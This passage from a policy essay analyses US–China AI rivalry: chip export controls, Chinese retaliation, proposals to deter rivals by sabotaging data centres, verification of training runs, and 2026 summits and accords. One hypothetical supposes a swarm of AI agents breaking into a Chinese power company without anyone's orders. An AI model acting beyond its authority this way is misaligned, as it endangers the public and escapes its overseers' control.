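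In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. The largest AI projects, by comparison, use hundreds of thousands of chips. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

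The US government seems divided over how far to hold China back, rather than steadily committed to crippling a rival. It allowed sales of powerful chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which would be unlikely if it feared Chinese domination above everything else. But it tightened the rules again within a year, which it would not have done if it cared only about money.

### How China has responded

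China has put more money into making its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, roughly as much as its first two funds combined. Huawei plans to start selling its Ascend 960 AI chip in 2027. The company's products still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and it tries to make up the difference partly by linking many chips together.

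Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies would probably take a much larger share of the home market as Beijing pushed for self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of it. But Chinese customers still wanted American chips when they could get them. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed data centre chips in its third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

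Beijing has also retaliated by restricting exports of minerals whose supply it largely controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of more chip-making tools and memory chips, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended these latest measures for a year.

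The exchange could have spiralled, since each side could describe its measures as a defence against the other's. But it ended in a truce because each side could do serious and immediate harm to the other's industry.

The November 2026 rule strained that truce. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks. Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026) notes that the rule came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, with a deadline on the minerals deal approaching.

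### Whether the controls slowed China or hardened it

The best evidence that the controls slowed China comes from Chinese leaders. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in core technologies. Chhabra (2025) quotes Xi in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony for Anthropic, and adds that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that manufacturers were probably making about a hundred times as many of them. Chhabra worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, and Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors lack chips, but he took the figures from Trump administration officials.

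If those figures were right, production of American-designed chips would have added about 400 times as much AI computing power as China's own production. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. China had older chips in stock, and its companies rented foreign ones, used smuggled ones, trained models on the output of American models and found more efficient methods. America's lead in models might be even shorter without the controls.

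China already wanted independence before the controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and Xi was calling for self-reliance in 2018, after Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and those sales help pay for Huawei's next chips. So the controls probably slowed China's AI and strengthened its chip industry.

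Which effect matters more depends on when AI could become decisive. If that is a few years away, delaying China now could be very valuable. If it is fifteen years away, China will probably be making good chips of its own by then, and the United States will have given up its sales and its leverage. Repeated reversals are hard to justify in either case, because China can buy chips whenever the controls loosen and sees why it can't rely on them whenever the controls tighten.

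By slowing China's rise, the controls also give the United States less reason to fear the future, which reduces any temptation to use force. But if they help the United States pull far ahead, China ends up in country B's position, and waiting becomes more dangerous for it. Losing trade also removes one of China's reasons to keep the peace, as the laboratory game with rockets suggested.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

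In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned of China overtaking America, and Wang had told Trump two months earlier that America must win the AI war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the three argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that no state should try because each knows this. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

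Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and bomb the building as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors think data centres are so vulnerable that the United States and China can already threaten each other with such sabotage. To keep this standoff stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build the largest data centres away from cities. They warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke attacks that could stop it.

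MAIM requires a state to act against a rival that has attacked nobody, based on a guess about what the rival's software will soon be able to do, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could monitor one another well enough, strike effectively enough or agree on what would justify a strike.

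Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which model is training inside it or how good its algorithms are. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in 2025 that states don't need perfect information. They argued that spies would probably notice a serious bid for superintelligence, because AI companies employ thousands of people and guard their secrets poorly. That is plausible for companies as they now operate. Spying would be harder if a government took over the work and put it behind military security, and fear of sabotage would give the government a reason to do that.

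It is also doubtful that sabotage would work. A company whose training run fails can restart from a saved copy or move to another site. Defenders of MAIM answer that a saboteur needs only to cause delay and can strike repeatedly, moving on to physical attacks if necessary. But more effective attacks are also riskier, which makes the threat to use them less believable. A hidden cyberattack risks little but may gain only weeks, while a missile could stop the work for much longer but might start a war between nuclear powers.

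The hardest part is deciding where to set red lines. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw one at the point where AI systems carry out AI research without people, and they point out that deterrence has often worked without precise limits. But companies approach this point gradually. AI already helps to build better AI, and nobody could say exactly when that help becomes a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that states would need clearer red lines that are easier to monitor.

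Like Tan, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a country afraid of losing may rush out an unsafe system. The option of sabotaging its rival can keep such a country from rushing only if it still has time to stop the rival and believes that it can.

Under MAIM, fear of domination would lead each side to hold back to avoid provoking the other. That could happen if both sides could watch each other's largest projects and knew which acts would lead to an attack. Otherwise, the threat of sabotage gives each side another reason to hide its project and finish it quickly.

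### What could lead to an open attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash argue in a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect a rival's AI to cause a large and threatening shift in power, believe that an attack would stop or seriously delay it, and see no better way to protect themselves. All three conditions would probably have to hold at once, so a leader who expects to catch up within a year, for example, has little reason to start a war.

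Katzke and Futerman expect a race to tempt rivals to attack. They point out that an attacker would need to destroy only enough data centres and chip factories to wipe out the leader's advantage, not the whole country, and might hope to keep such a war limited. They think a state could race without this risk if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals expected to win the race themselves. These possibilities offer little reassurance to a state that wants a long and obvious lead.

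Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why leaders would hold back from attacking a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks or strikes would eliminate a rival's programme. Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have attacked them, and even a successful strike can backfire. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein pursued nuclear weapons in secret and with more resources.

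Powell's formula seems to support this optimism, because no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destroys half the prize or more. But the formula assumes that war will be just as destructive after the shift. Suppose a nuclear war today would destroy 60% of the prize, leaving 40. With a 60% chance of winning, B can expect 0.6 × 40 = 24 from fighting. If war stayed that destructive, A could get only 40 from fighting even if it were certain to win, so B could keep up to 60 by waiting. But if A's AI could disable B's nuclear weapons and win without damage, A could demand everything, and B would do better to fight now for an expected 24 than to wait and get nothing.

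Nuclear weapons therefore hold states back only as long as leaders expect the weapons to keep working. Fearon gives good reasons to think they will, and a leader who regards nuclear war as worse than submission would not fight anyway. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over a much smaller change in the balance of power than advocates of racing predict. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders who had dismissed superintelligence might then change their minds and have very little time to decide what to do.

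*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, adds that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength. A company or government that exaggerates its progress might frighten a rival into attacking a project that was years from success. At present, though, the conditions for an open attack on either country's data centres don't seem to exist, since leaders have shown little sign of believing that their rival is about to disarm them. Hidden sabotage is more likely because it is cheaper and easier to deny.

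### Taiwan

The most exposed part of America's AI programme is its supply of chips from Taiwan, where factories make the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those designed by Nvidia. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. If Chinese leaders decided they had to slow American AI, they could do so by blockading Taiwan, without attacking the United States itself. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

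Such a blockade would work slowly. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so the blockade would do little to stop a project that was months from success, though it would do more harm to one that needed several more years of new chips. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would therefore have to act early, when the evidence of danger was weakest. China probably couldn't take over the chip supply, since the factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers, and might not survive the fighting.

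Chip controls affect this calculation too. If Chinese companies can't buy Taiwan's best chips, China loses less if Taiwan's factories stop. It would still lose a great deal, because it needs ordinary chips for its cars, phones and machinery. Chhabra puts China's semiconductor imports in 2024 at more than $400 billion, more than it spent on oil.

The United States is trying to make itself less vulnerable by bringing chip production home, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, already makes advanced chips in Arizona. As this production grows, China will have less to gain from cutting off Taiwan. But some Taiwanese worry that the United States will then have less reason to defend them.

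## What the fear does to agreements, and what reduces it

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and send inspectors into every country. The United States would give up its atomic bombs, but only once the whole system was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted governments to ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, and to settle the details of inspection afterwards.

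Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its nuclear monopoly while foreigners mapped Soviet industry. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Both governments might have preferred a world without the bomb, but neither would go first, and the talks failed. Similar problems now hinder an agreement on AI.

### Why frightened rivals turn down good offers

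People judge an offer partly by who makes it. In 1986 the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked Americans about a plan to cut nuclear weapons. About 90% thought it was even-handed or good for their country if they believed President Reagan had proposed it, but 44% did if they believed it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Even a real concession can fail to reassure the other side. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. No Soviet action could have changed his mind, because he took hostility as proof of bad intentions and dismissed restraint as a cunning use of manpower.

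President Trump reacted similarly to Chinese calls for joint safety rules. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September 2026, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He may be right, since a country that is behind gains from a pause. But China would ask for the same thing if its only motive were fear of being dominated, so the request is weak evidence of its motives.

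Inspections can also look like spying, and sometimes they are. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as an espionage plot. In the 1990s American intelligence did use United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's government. Trump has ruled out much openness about AI for a related reason, saying that the United States was at least a year ahead and that a leader doesn't "open it up".

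The hardest problem is that each side wants to hold back only while it is ahead. Dario Amodei would let the democracies slow down by no more than their lead, and wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that keeping the lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese leaders who learned as children that backward countries get beaten would see this as a request that China stay behind.

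Countries sometimes accept being weaker than their rivals. In 1922 Japan agreed to have three battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In return, both promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, so even a smaller Japanese fleet could defend its home waters. Many Japanese naval officers still hated the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. For AI, an equivalent might be an American promise, verifiable by China, not to develop ways of disabling China's nuclear weapons. Without a promise like that, China would still have a reason to break any limit that kept the United States ahead.

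### Concessions that an expansionist would refuse

A security seeker can try to break the deadlock through reassurance, by convincing a rival that it wants only to be safe. Speeches alone can't do this, because an expansionist can give the same speech. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd argues that it takes a costly signal to convince a rival, meaning a concession that a security seeker can accept but an expansionist would find too damaging.

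Suppose country A is 60% sure that B is a security seeker, but needs to be 83% sure before it will hold back. If B is a security seeker, winning A's trust would end the arms race, which is worth 2 to B. If B is an expansionist, A's trust is worth 3, because B could then arm while A relaxed. B can scrap some of its tanks. A security seeker would lose 3 by scrapping them all, since it needs some for defence, but an expansionist would lose 10, since it can't conquer anyone without them. Scrapping half would halve the loss.

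| Share of its tanks that B scraps | Cost to a security seeker | Cost to an expansionist | Who would do it to win A's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (B only gives a speech) | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1 | Both |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5 | Only a security seeker |
| 100% | 3 | 10 | Neither |

The speech and the 10% cut leave A as suspicious as before. A 50% cut should convince it, as should any cut between 30% and 67%. The concession must also be something an expansionist particularly needs. If B burned money, which hurts both types equally, any sum large enough to deter an expansionist would also deter a security seeker.

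The more an expansionist could gain by deceiving its rival, the harder it is for a security seeker to reassure that rival. A security seeker will scrap at most 67% of its tanks. If deceiving A were worth more than about 6.7 to an expansionist, it would scrap that many too, so A could learn nothing from any cut a security seeker was willing to make. A country that could use its rival's trust to gain a decisive strategic advantage might well value deception that highly. Anything that made such an advantage less likely would therefore make honest concessions more believable.

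Many friendly gestures in AI are unconvincing because an expansionist could make them and lose almost nothing. It could publish safety research or pay for a joint institute. It could even pause its largest training run, since it could save the work and resume later. Dismantling a data centre, or moving chips to a site that the rival's inspectors guard, would be harder to fake. By this standard, China's calls for shared rules are also weak evidence of its intentions. In October 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An offer to let foreign inspectors into China's largest data centres would be much stronger evidence.

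### How Gorbachev convinced the West

Gorbachev's first gestures were easy to dismiss. When he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the Americans to do the same, the Reagan administration called the move propaganda because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests.

His later concessions cost far more:

- In December 1987 he signed a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.
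- In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks, without asking for anything in return. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire.
- In February 1989 the last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan.
- Later in 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, although hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were stationed there.

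An army needs tank divisions and river-crossing units to invade western Europe, so a leader who planned to invade would have been very reluctant to give them up. Kydd regards these steps as costly signals that built Western trust, though it took several of them. In January 1989, after the speech at the United Nations, the incoming national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance. That was much harder to believe after the Berlin Wall fell in November.

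The Soviet economy was failing, however, and Gorbachev badly needed to spend less on the army. An expansionist in his position might have made some of the same cuts. But a Soviet Union with fewer tanks was less of a threat whatever its leader wanted, so the West could relax without first knowing his motives.

Honest concessions in one field also didn't guarantee honesty in another. The Soviet Union kept up its illegal biological weapons programme throughout these years. Gorbachev's reassurance worked best for forces that Western governments could see, such as tank divisions, but much of the work on advanced AI is harder to observe, like the work of a hidden laboratory.

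Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to copy Gorbachev. Although his case best shows how concessions can end a rivalry, Beijing sees it as an example of how a regime can fall by making them. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the end of 1991, and Xi Jinping reportedly told party officials in 2012 that it had collapsed because nobody was man enough to stand up and resist.

### When a concession makes things worse

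In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two opposing explanations of why rivals become more hostile. In the spiral model, both sides want security but frighten each other, as many people believe happened before 1914. In the deterrence model, one side is an expansionist who tests the other for weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s. A state that mistakes one situation for the other can make the danger worse, because the two call for different responses.

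| | The rival is a security seeker | The rival is an expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Make a concession | It calms down | It demands more |
| Stand firm | It grows more afraid and arms | It backs down |

A government that misjudges whether its rival is frightened or expansionist will find the mistake hard to correct, because it may see the failure of its policy as a reason for more of the same. If it stands firm against a rival that is merely frightened, the rival arms, and the government concludes that it should have been firmer. If it makes concessions to an expansionist rival, it can explain each new demand as a sign that the rival still feels unsafe.

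Suppose a concession would do five times as much harm if the rival is an expansionist as it would do good if the rival is a security seeker. A government should then make it only if it thinks the rival is at least five times as likely to be a security seeker. If it is less sure, it can offer a smaller concession. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that a country should announce a series of modest steps and carry them out, continuing for some time even if the rival does nothing in return. It would take larger and riskier steps only if the rival reciprocated, and would always keep enough strength to survive having misjudged the rival.

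President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. If the Soviets had carried on testing, the Americans could have resumed. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, ending a spiral requires one side to act peacefully while the other still looks hostile, and small steps can be a way to do that.

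Kennedy's offer carried little risk because scientists could detect an atmospheric test from thousands of miles away. An American president who paused a training run would find it much harder to know whether China had paused too. The size of the first step either country can safely take in AI therefore depends on what it can check.

### What inspectors could check

Even in a trust dilemma, the kind of moratorium Roussel and colleagues studied lasts only while each side believes the other is keeping it. Researchers have suggested several things inspectors could monitor.

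| What they would check | How they could do it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them as they leave the factory and follow large sales | Smuggled chips, and chips from factories that refuse inspectors |
| Data centres | Look for buildings, cooling equipment and power lines by satellite | What the machines inside are doing |
| Training runs | Compare records kept by the chips with the developer's own account | Runs on chips that nobody declared |
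| Developers | Place evaluators inside the companies | Secret work elsewhere, such as in a military laboratory |

Chips are the easiest place to start verifying an agreement, because only a few factories can make the best ones. But American export controls encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors can't see into. Controls that slow China now may therefore make a future agreement harder to verify.

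Checking a training run is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, ask the developer for a record of its training runs, and repeat small parts of the work to see whether the fingerprints match. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors would need to examine only 300 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used, however many chips the country had. If it used 0.1%, they would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

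None of this would reveal a better algorithm. If new methods cut the computing power a project needs by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. A limit that was strict at first would soon restrict very little. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem. The superpowers' 1972 agreement limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile.

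Inspectors would also struggle to stop companies from using AI to build better AI, the activity that worries Amodei most. A company could do this with a legally trained model, on the same machines that serve its customers. People inside the company would have the best chance of noticing. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. These evaluators may reassure Americans, but China would have little reason to trust people chosen by an American company.

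### Inspections that reveal too much

Katzke and Futerman attribute the failure of many arms treaties to a trade-off between transparency and security, an idea they take from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had resisted inspections after the 1991 Gulf War partly because he feared showing Iran how weak Iraq had become.

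The space between these dangers can be narrow, as in the trust dilemma where the loser is dominated. A country in that game holds back only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is only 70% sure, and inspectors never wrongly accuse an honest rival. If the inspectors would catch a cheat at least 53% of the time, a clean report raises the country's confidence to at least 83%, so it holds back.

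Suppose that inspections run both ways, and that the country loses secrets worth 0.5 by opening its own sites. Before it will agree not to race, it must be 92% sure that its rival is honest, and inspectors must catch a cheat 79% of the time. If the lost secrets are worth 1, it will race even if it is certain that the rival is honest. So more thorough inspections are better at catching cheats, but they can make a treaty less likely because they expose more secrets.

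Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid this problem, even though they expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They rely on research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that countries agree most easily to control a technology when its military form looks different from its civilian form and when it isn't integrated into the rest of society. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions, because it would be distinctive and nobody would depend on it yet. A government could also keep the machines that train such a system separate from those that run its military AI, so that inspectors would see less of the military work.

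That was more convincing in December 2024, when they wrote with a state project like the Manhattan Project in mind. No such project has appeared. Instead, American companies are working towards superintelligence by improving the models they already sell to businesses and the armed forces. An inspector looking for a forbidden project would have to examine some of the country's most valuable commercial secrets.

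Inspectors can sometimes learn what they need without going inside. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. They could examine any vehicle leaving the plant that was big enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to move freely inside. Inspectors at a data centre might similarly measure its electricity use, or check that its chips were not connected in the way a giant training run requires, without seeing a model. Such methods would suit a limit on the size of training runs much better than a limit on what an AI can do.

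### The Washington summit and its sequel

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI by November, but they did not agree to limit anything. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

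Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

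If it works, the channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's orders, Chinese leaders might take this for the start of an attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could persuade them to wait. The superpowers set up a hotline for the same purpose in 1963, after the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters during the Cuban missile crisis. But the hotline did not end the arms race, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in 1986. The AI channel likewise reduces the fear of an accidental war, but not the fear of domination or the advantage of finishing first.

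The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention a military pledge. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither could easily check whether the other was keeping it, since a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. An expansionist could also keep the pledge and still attempt a conquest, as long as a human was involved in the decision.

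A less noticed result of the Shenzhen meeting might do more to reduce what a country could gain by winning the AI race. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, have so far agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. But if the talks led the three countries to leave one another's nuclear command systems and submarines alone, and gave them some way to check, a lead in AI would be less likely to become a decisive strategic advantage.

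Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who has studied the race to AGI, doubts that the United States and China will soon go much further. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also stressed how much AI matters for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

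### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after the Washington summit ended, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", and China agreed at the summit to use the term too. This could cause trouble later, because a treaty banning superintelligence would need a word that distinguishes it from ordinary AI.

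Deadlines were added to the accord in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should look for.

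The accord could reduce the companies' fear of one another. A credible audit could show that a rival was safer than it seemed, which would weaken Tan's saviour premium, the incentive to hurry because one's own AI seems safer than a rival's. To be credible, an audit would need demanding standards and auditors who could publish bad news. But an audit might also confirm a company's worst suspicions about a rival and give it a better reason to hurry.

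The accord does little to reassure China. Its leaders fear what the United States might do with a powerful AI that works as intended, and better internal controls make such an AI more likely. The accord also doesn't reduce what the winner stands to gain, since it doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI or require the winner to share anything.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has made the most ambitious of these proposals. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage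 those risks. And AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

Nobody can yet guarantee the first aim. Britain's AI Security Institute warned on the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

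The third aim is the most relevant to fear. If independent experts could examine the leading projects in both America and China, each government would have better evidence of what the other was building. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help in testing models. Inspectors from a third country could confirm that a developer was obeying the rules without passing on its secrets, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than with almost anyone else, so China would probably want inspectors from elsewhere, or its own.

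As it stands, the compact would ease the fear of losing control of AI more than the fear of domination. A country could meet all four aims and still build a system powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals. The reward for winning the race would shrink only if governments added a limit on the largest projects or a way to share the benefits.

Even the present version will be hard to agree on. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Xi has repeatedly called for shared rules, but Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated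 AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A British law that bound London-based Google DeepMind would have been a stronger signal of commitment than a speech.
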